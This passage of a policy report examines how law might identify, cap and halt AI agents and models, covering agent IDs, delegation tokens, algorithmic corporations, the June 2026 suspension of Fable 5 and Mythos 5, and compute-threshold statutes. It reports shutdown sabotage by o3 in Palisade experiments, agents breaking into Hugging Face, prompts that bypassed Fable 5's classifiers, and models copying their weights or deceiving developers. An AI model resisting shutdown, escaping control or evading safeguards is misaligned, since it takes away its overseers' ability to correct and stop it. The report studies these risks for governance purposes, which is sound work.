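Losses from errors can also exceed the individual limit, because copies of an agent share their faults. If a company runs fifty purchasing agents, each limited to $500 a day, a fault in one agent's working memory can cost at most $500 a day, but a fault in the instructions they all share can cost $25,000 a day.

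## Telling agents apart and tying each to an owner

A cap on each agent does little unless someone can count the agents and find out who runs them. Arbel and colleagues treat these as separate problems. *Thin identity* ties everything an AI does to a human principal, much as banks must establish who their customers are. *Thick identity* separates AI agents from one another, so that each agent counted corresponds to a single, lasting set of goals.

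In their story of the slow home network, an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the illegal connection, and nobody admits to running it. Thin identity would let the FBI trace the agent to the person or company behind it, while thick identity would show whether it belonged with the household's other Claudes or was pursuing other goals.

Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because they want courts to penalise AIs directly. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits a murder. Fining Walmart alone would do little, because the employee knows the plan and can stop it most easily. Similarly, an agent's user can't foresee or watch every decision, so the law should be able to take away something the agent needs for its goal. This only requires that AIs change their behaviour in response to penalties, not that they have feelings.

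The penalty has to fall on the right unit. In one example, Anna and Betty are twins. If Anna takes the blame whenever either misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. But if each is happy whenever either gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

A cap on spending or computing depends mainly on thin identity, because it is meant to limit what one controller can do through any number of agents. Thick identity matters when the controller has lost track of what the agents are doing, or when no one can find a controller.

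### Why the model, the instance and the conversation all fail

Counting each model as one agent doesn't work, because everyone who uses Claude would then share an agent. Even two instances working for the same person may have conflicting instructions, such as one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book a flight to Copenhagen. One job can also involve many models, as in Perplexity's Computer.

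If each *instance* counts as one agent, the household's Claudes are eighteen agents even though they share a job. An agent that passes its notes to a fresh instance before shutting down would count as two.

A *conversation*, the running record of messages and results, holds the task and the memory and can outlast any instance. But anyone can copy it halfway through and continue each copy separately. Over several months an operator might also update the weights, rewrite the system prompt and delete old memories. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank, and no rule determines when the agent becomes a new one.

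Counting goals directly isn't possible either, because nobody can reliably read them from the weights, and two instances can behave alike for different reasons. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat their copies as part of themselves, but the added line might have had this effect just by making the prompt more alarming.

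### Identifiers issued by deployers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which the deployer issues when a user opens a new chat or starts an agent. The ID contains a unique code and can link to safety documentation, past incidents and the IDs of any agents that started this one or that it started. The agent's software sends the ID to each bank, website or telephone service it uses, and the service can check the deployer's digital signature.

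Agents without an ID could still use most services, though a service might limit how many requests they make. Chan and colleagues think requiring an ID makes most sense for large payments and for contacting people. Suppose an agent starts dozens of others, through several deployers, to make scam calls. If the telephone company keeps each calling agent's ID, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and ask its deployer who the user was.

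The link between an agent and its owner breaks easily. A user can paste one instance's inputs into a new instance without the deployer recording any connection between the two. Someone who runs an open model at home has no deployer to issue an ID, although Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service like the one that issues security certificates to websites. People could also lend their IDs. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying its identity to particular hardware.

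IDs also make it possible to count agents, but they don't limit how many one person can run. A user who opens a thousand chats gets a thousand valid IDs. A service can tell that they all belong to one person only if it knows who the user is, and Chan and colleagues would include that information in IDs only where the stakes are high, because of the risk to privacy. The deployer could instead keep its own record of which user each ID belongs to, but then only the deployer could count a user's agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as open questions when IDs should identify the user and whether a registry is needed.

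### Delegation signed by the user

An ID alone doesn't prove that anyone authorised the agent to act. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users, and the services involved can't tell an agent's actions from its user's.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the user sign a permission instead. The user logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are to other websites, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a *delegation token*, a small digital file that refers to both the user and the agent and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A website checks the file with the identity provider before letting the agent in.

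To buy a flight, the agent would go to a booking site that already holds the user's card details and can enforce a spending limit. Each website would decide whether to admit agents without a token, but a website can only turn away agents it recognises as agents.

Because every token refers to a user, a shop could add up what all of one user's agents spend there. It couldn't see what they spend elsewhere, so a limit of $1,000 a day at each shop would allow $20,000 a day across twenty shops unless someone pools the records. The link to the user can also be weak, since South and colleagues would accept an email account, and most people can easily open another one.

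Sub-agents make this harder. South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one service act for a user at another. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth 2.0 works well when a user delegates directly to an agent. But they found no standard in use for checking longer chains of delegation, in which each agent should pass on no more permission than it received.

### Registration as a condition of doing business

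Identifiers and delegation tokens work only where services choose to check them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that governments require agents to register publicly before taking part in legal transactions, and require businesses to verify the registration of any agent they deal with. The register could also name the person or company responsible for the agent, so an injured party would know where to send legal papers. Hadfield argues that private registers can't do this for everyone because they manage relationships only among their own members.

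If an agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration, and businesses would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". Revocation would end the agent's lawful business, but the program could keep running.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would register companies instead of individual agents. Their *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work as follows:

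1. One or more people form the company and disclose that they own it. A change of ownership takes effect only when the owners record it publicly.
2. A public registry gives the A-corp a unique number and publishes a key that anyone can use to check its digital signatures.
3. The owners give the matching private key to an AI manager, which can then act for the company.
4. The manager issues certificates with narrower powers to other AIs and can withdraw them. In the home network story, one Claude might be able to inspect the settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.
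5. A bank or shop checks an agent's certificate against the registry and rejects any action outside its powers.
6. The law treats every action taken with a valid certificate as the company's own. The company can't escape by arguing that a sub-agent went too far, and an action without a certificate isn't the company's at all.

A cap of $1,000 a day on the A-corp would cover all the household's Claudes, along with any GPT or Qwen agents that used its certificates, so nobody would have to decide whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen. A victim could sue a company with assets and a known owner. The owner would normally risk only what they had put into the company, though courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud.

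### Why scarce resources might create stable agents

This design deals with thin identity. The argument that it also produces thick identity is more speculative. It starts from the "resource constraint thesis" that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all computing, whatever its goal. If AIs can hold these things only through A-corps, the manager with the private key has something to lose, because another AI with broad powers could spend the company's assets on a different goal or do something illegal for which the company would have to pay.

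The manager therefore has reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. Suppose the Claude booking the Istanbul flight holds the key, and the Copenhagen Claude asks for a role. The manager might let the Copenhagen Claude only compare prices for a car to the airport. The Copenhagen Claude might accept, because it can't do anything without an A-corp.

Some managers will choose badly. Rival AIs inside the company would then race to spend its assets until it could no longer buy the computing power they run on. The authors expect these A-corps to die out, just as badly run firms go bankrupt, and the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals. Applying the law would not require knowing what those goals were or how many AIs were involved.

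The A-corp paper comes with an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their choices as legal penalties change. This is some evidence that models respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that A-corps would settle into stable units. Bankruptcy removes bad A-corps only after they have failed, and a failed company may have too little left to pay the people it harmed.

The argument also requires that AIs have no other way to get computing power. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen file of weights to DNA in a test tube, which is harmless until someone provides the resources to use it. But anyone who already owns enough chips can run the weights without checking a certificate.

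The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are another reason for doubt, because they formed a group that matched none of the units their operator had set up. But they had no property to lose, so the attack wasn't a fair test of the theory.

### One owner, many A-corps

A cap on each A-corp has the same weakness as a cap on each agent if one owner can form a thousand A-corps. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues say they expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, and they think dividing a business into many companies would make it harder to run. They note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

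That answer works for a business with no reason to split itself up, but a cap gives it one. At a 2% profit on spending, an extra A-corp that cost $500 to register and could spend $1,000 a day would pay for itself in 25 days. The capital an owner puts into an A-corp isn't lost either, since the owner still owns the company.

The better remedy is to use the registry's record of who owns each A-corp. A regulator could add up all the A-corps with the same owner and apply one cap to the total. The cap would then attach to the owner, and the A-corps would supply the records needed to enforce it. This would be only as reliable as the ownership records, and people have long used shell companies to hide what they own.

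AIs that never join an A-corp are a bigger gap. Arbel and colleagues expect lenders and suppliers to prefer dealing with A-corps, because they would have someone to sue, but they don't think voluntary adoption will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI and had no chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false credentials. Money launderers and buyers of illegal goods prefer anonymity, and other businesses will avoid checking because it costs money and not knowing gives them an excuse.

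The proposal would therefore legally require AIs taking economically significant actions to have an A-corp, and businesses dealing with them to verify its credentials. Businesses that failed to check could share liability for harm the AI caused, and unregistered agents could lose access to the financial system. A milder version would apply only to fields such as finance and healthcare. The owner's name could stay hidden from the other party in ordinary transactions, as a cardholder's identity can stay with the bank that issued the card.

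### What governments and standards bodies have adopted

In April 2026, most methods for telling agents apart and tying each to an owner existed only as proposals. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards and policy documents and rated only one entry as ready for use, the related WIMSE and SPIFFE standards for identifying running software. SPIFFE gives each running process a short-lived certificate after checking where and how it is running. It doesn't determine what the process may do, and one agent design can run as thousands of processes at once.

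Company practice was further behind. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which don't show which agent did what. The United States had no federal law on AI identity, and its standards agency, NIST, had published a concept paper without implementation instructions. The European Union's digital identity wallet is for citizens, not AI agents. Singapore issued a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, but Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

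Wyoming and Tennessee come closest to having a company form for AI, since they recognise organisations that members govern through software. Arbel and colleagues see these laws as a precedent, although the blockchain technology behind many such organisations was designed for anonymity, whereas A-corps are meant to identify who is responsible for an AI.

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, in which Arbel and colleagues summarize their own proposal, describes the bill's terms. An automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, and it would be liable with its assets for harm its agents caused. Arbel and colleagues approve of the liability rule but object that the bill includes no registry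 of agents' keys and no disclosure of the company's real owners. A victim might know that an automated company was responsible but be unable to find out which one.

### Whether A-corps would hand power to AIs

President Javier Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*. Days later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it, warning that legal personhood would give AIs a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the law can only determine whether they do so anonymously or under registered names.

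Their article addresses the wider objection that successful A-corps could leave AIs in control of much of the economy. They reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that build the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could ban AIs from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it built a record of trustworthiness. But the proposal sets no limit on how many A-corps one firm may own, so the same few companies could own most of them. It also relies on elected governments staying independent of very rich companies.

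The claim that AIs will enter these systems whatever the law does is also hard to reconcile with the authors' enforcement plan. They expect mandatory registration to leave unregistered AIs little room to act in legitimate business. A government able to enforce that rule could also refuse to register companies run by AIs, or limit how many each owner may have.

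## Limiting what may be done with a set of weights

A limit on a model avoids the problem of telling agents apart and finding their owners. If a rule covers everything that runs from one file of weights, nobody has to decide whether the household's Claudes are one agent or eighteen. The developers of most leading models don't publish that file, so a single change on the machines where they run it affects every instance. If they turn the model off, customers can't keep access by opening more accounts.

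A *bar on release* keeps a model from all outside users. OpenAI imposed one on itself when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Under *staged access*, a developer first gives a model to a few chosen users. In June 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. DW reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A developer can also release a model but withhold some features, as OpenAI did when it restricted the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Some of these are *classifiers*, small AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that a trick that gets slightly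 past the classifiers still doesn't get a dangerous request through.

A *ceiling on running copies* would limit how many instances of a model can run at once. The developer could enforce it easily, because its own systems start every instance. A customer could not get around a ceiling of 100,000 by opening more accounts, because all accounts would share it. One heavy user could use up the whole ceiling, so the developer would also need to limit each customer.

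If a limit on instances applies to each model separately, a developer can get around it by copying models instead of agents. With a limit of 100,000 instances per model, a developer with ten models may run a million. Training ten leading models from scratch would be extremely expensive, but fine-tuning one model ten times, which means training it a little further on new data, is cheap. The limit therefore only works if all ten versions share it.

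An *order to suspend* switches off a model that people are already using. The US government first did this in June 2026, using a law written for exports.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

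The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow trick that had exposed a few minor, known flaws.

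Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested reproduced the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to gain a lot from this result. But if the tests are right, the order left in use at least eight other models that could do the same work as the one it removed.

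Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence before exporting a specified item. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In its letter to Anthropic, it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

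It is doubtful that either provision covers the use of a chatbot, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sees only the model's replies, never its weights or source code. The department's 2016 rule did not count "potential access" to a technology as a release, and the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these controls. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

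The government's best reply is probably that access might eventually give away much of what the weights contain, through distillation. The Harvard essay doubts that this would persuade a court. Programmers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules still exclude finished programs from this kind of control.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model. A control on weights alone fits export law best, but it would have done the least about the problem. Customers never receive the weights, so ordinary users would have kept their access. The control would instead have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the fault.

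The Commerce Department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). His letter removed the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

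By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's list includes earlier access for government testers, quick warnings about ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government research.

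The suspension did well on the enforcement test, since one letter led one company to switch off two models within hours. But it was poorly targeted, because an order about foreigners also cut off every American user, including security professionals who wanted the models for defence. A company could have complied more narrowly if it had collected its customers' nationalities before the letter arrived.

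Nobody had agreed beforehand on what kind of fault would justify a halt, either. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is for an attacker to use, and how easy it is to find. The June method would presumably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests with other models hold up.

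### Who could halt a model under the new bills

Congress has not passed a law designed for halting a model. Two proposals would create one. They set almost the same threshold of harm but let different people decide whether to halt a model.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925) applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending in committee. The other proposal is Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the text among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

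| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| How close | "Present or impending" | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Source of harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from control |
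| What may be stopped | Development, release or internal use, in whole or in part | Release or use |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a *provisional order* after preliminarily determining that the risk exists. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger were too imminent. The order would last at most 45 days. To go further, the Secretary would have to issue a *final order* supported by a written finding of the facts. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

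The government would bear a light burden of proof. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and Commerce would have to show that "adequate evidence," which the bill doesn't define, supports the order. The Secretary could appoint the officer who hears the case. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, and a judge could overturn the final order only if it were arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A developer could thus lose a model for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June suspension, before any court looked at the evidence.

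The Secretary could issue narrow orders that restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, or that allow a model only with specified safeguards. That would probably permit a limit on the number of running copies, and it would let Commerce stop Mythos 5 while leaving Fable 5 alone. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

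Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce Department officials would have to persuade a judge before a model could be shut down, even if they were sure of the risk, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes. Independent evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same deadline for the FRONTIER Act. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft give the size of harm the judge would require but not the strength of evidence. The standard of evidence matters as much as having a judge decide, since a court that accepted a preliminary showing might act nearly as fast as the Secretary.

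Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in the law it is proposing, since it would be subject to it and was the company the government halted in June. It also objected to a provision in a separate Senate draft that would give Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to a second-hand report in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong. The June dispute was about a factual question, whether Fable 5 added anything to what other models could do, and a judge could have heard evidence from both sides in less than 19 days.

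If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, neither proposal would have allowed the June order, because a few known software flaws fall far short of fifty deaths. If Sacks's account is right, there might be a case for such an order. Both proposals also try to close off other ways of restricting a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, any other federal action to restrict a model would be unenforceable if the government acted in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid this rule by giving an ordinary national-security reason, and the June letter gave no details of the concern behind it.

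A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security and require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). This requirement is useful whoever has the power to order a halt, because an order achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out.

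### Copies the developer doesn't run

All of these powers depend on the developer holding the only copies. An order under the FRONTIER Act covers almost any modified version of the weights, including those made by fine-tuning, by merging with another model, or by quantization and pruning, which shrink a model so that it runs on less hardware. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A stranger who fine-tunes a downloaded copy at home belongs to none of these groups, so the order may cover the stranger's model without binding anyone who can switch it off.

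Open weights are the largest gap, because no developer can recall them. Reddie says this is why open models have so far not faced export restrictions. A limit is most useful before the weights are published. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires the developer to publish a new transparency report on the model's abilities and risks. An emergency order could also block the release, but after release it could only stop the developer from using or distributing its own copies.

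Theft has a similar effect, though the developer doesn't choose it. The bill requires developers to protect unpublished weights and to report any theft to the government. It also treats a model's escape from control as a possible catastrophic risk, which would include a model copying its own weights to outside machines. An order issued after either event would go to the developer, who would no longer control the copy. The copy still needs chips to run, so an effective order would have to go to whoever owns them.

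Distillation lets a laboratory extract a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models by sending them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Halting the original model stops further questions, but it can't remove what the other laboratory's model has already learned.

The effect of a halt also depends on how far open models lag behind the halted one. Suppose open models take *L* months after a closed model's release to match it at some dangerous task, and the government halts the closed model *a* months after release. The halt keeps the ability out of general reach for at most *L* − *a* months. If the lag is nine months and the halt comes three months after release, that is at most six months. A halt might lengthen *L* somewhat by ending distillation from the closed model.

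The lag has to be measured for the task in question, since a model that trails by many months on average may have caught up on one narrow skill. Kimi K2.7, from a family whose makers have published earlier versions for anyone to download, matched Fable 5 on the Amazon report's vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests within weeks of Fable 5's release. For those tasks *L* was effectively zero, and the suspension gained no time. The lag is presumably longer for the more advanced attacks that Anthropic says only Mythos 5 can carry out, and a halt would be more useful there.

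### When two versions are the same model

The June letter identified its targets by name. That works when a company is trying to comply, but developers choose the names, so one that wanted to evade an order could quickly rename its model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies using Anthropic's models to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, any of which might still send requests to a suspended model.

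A limit that identifies the weights by their exact file works worse, because anyone can make a different file by changing one number among billions, without changing how the model behaves.

The FRONTIER Act mostly uses descent to determine which other models a halt order covers. A model counts if someone made it by modifying the halted model's weights, or trained it "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The second rule applies only to models developed after the developer receives the order. If Commerce halts a model on 1 September, a fine-tuned version from August is covered, but a distilled model finished in August isn't unless the order names it. It is unclear whether a distilled model begun in August and finished in October is covered.

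"Substantial part" will also cause trouble, because the bill gives no percentage. A model trained mostly on public web pages will have absorbed some text that the halted model wrote, and nobody would want to halt it for that. A model trained on ten million answers from the halted model is plainly its descendant. To judge cases between these, a regulator would need records of the training data, which a laboratory that distilled in secret won't supply. The rule for merged models has no minimum at all, so a model with a tiny contribution from the halted one falls under the order unless the Secretary exempts it.

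The other possible test is capability. In the policy framework that its draft bill follows, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. A capability test works even when a developer hides a model's origins. It also covers models unrelated to the halted one, which is appropriate if the capability is the danger. Under this test, Commerce would have had to decide in June whether to halt GPT-5.5 along with Fable 5. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models of comparable capability.

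A workable definition would combine descent with capability. On the first day, an order would cover models by descent, because a developer can trace that from its own records in hours, whereas testing takes longer. Harmless descendants, such as a small version that can no longer do the dangerous task, could then be exempted on the basis of capability. The definition would also have to treat safeguards separately from the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model by descent, but most users could reach only the version with the classifiers attached, and a rule that did not distinguish the two would have to halt both or neither.

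## What the laws keyed to training compute require

Emergency orders like the one that stopped Fable 5 are rare. Most of a leading developer's legal obligations come from statutes that apply once training passes a set number of operations, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already work this way. Laws similar to California's take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, and a bill in Congress uses a different test.

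### The European presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

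The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that comes with "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to judge, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

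Article 52 lets a provider contest the presumption by submitting evidence, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, as those models improve, the argument should get easier to make for a model trained with a given amount of compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2024 and is well behind it now.

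The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The Commission could therefore place a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the upper tier if it had 40,000 business customers. The provider could ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the designation.

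The Commission can also raise or lower the 10^25 figure without a new law, by adopting a *delegated act*. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models in the upper tier. They must test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must report serious incidents without undue delay. They must protect the model and the equipment that holds it against attack, including theft of the weights. The exemption for open-source models doesn't apply in this tier.

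### The Commission's guidelines and the one-third rule

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these provisions. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act, so firms have good reason to follow them.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The compute figure is only a guide. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count.

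They also deal with firms that modify someone else's model. Such a firm becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If *o* is the original training compute and *m* is what the modification used, the condition is:

*m* > *o*/3

A firm that modifies a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of that amount, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, for the modification. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A firm that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk this way owes duties only for its modification, such as describing what it changed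 and which new data it used.

The rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for their own customers. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A firm can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests using a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold.

### California's two tiers

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to a *frontier developer*, a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is nearly the same as the EU's general-purpose model. Computing the developer intends to use counts towards the total, so the duties can begin before the model exists.

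Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. AGORA's copy of the law requires mostly ordinary product information: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report such a risk.

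A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It owes several more things:

- It must publish a framework explaining how it handles ten matters, including how it decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.
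- It must follow the framework, review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them.
- It must normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models.
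- It must give safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

The revenue test means that two developers of equally capable models can have very different legal duties. One that trained at 10^27 FLOP and earned $400 million last year has no legal duty to write a framework. The legislature recognized this in the law's opening findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

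The incident rules are also narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief could run the weights for months before any California reporting deadline began. Loss of control of a model counts only under the same condition. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident would probably be reportable only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

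The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, including who counts as a large frontier developer, are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, so the 10^26 figure will stay until it passes another law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes which companies to cover as an open question. It says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, by trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government check their claims.

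### New York, Illinois and the missing distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act was quite different when the legislature first passed it in 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also counted a model trained on a frontier model's outputs as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Without such a distillation clause, a distilled model can stay below any compute threshold.

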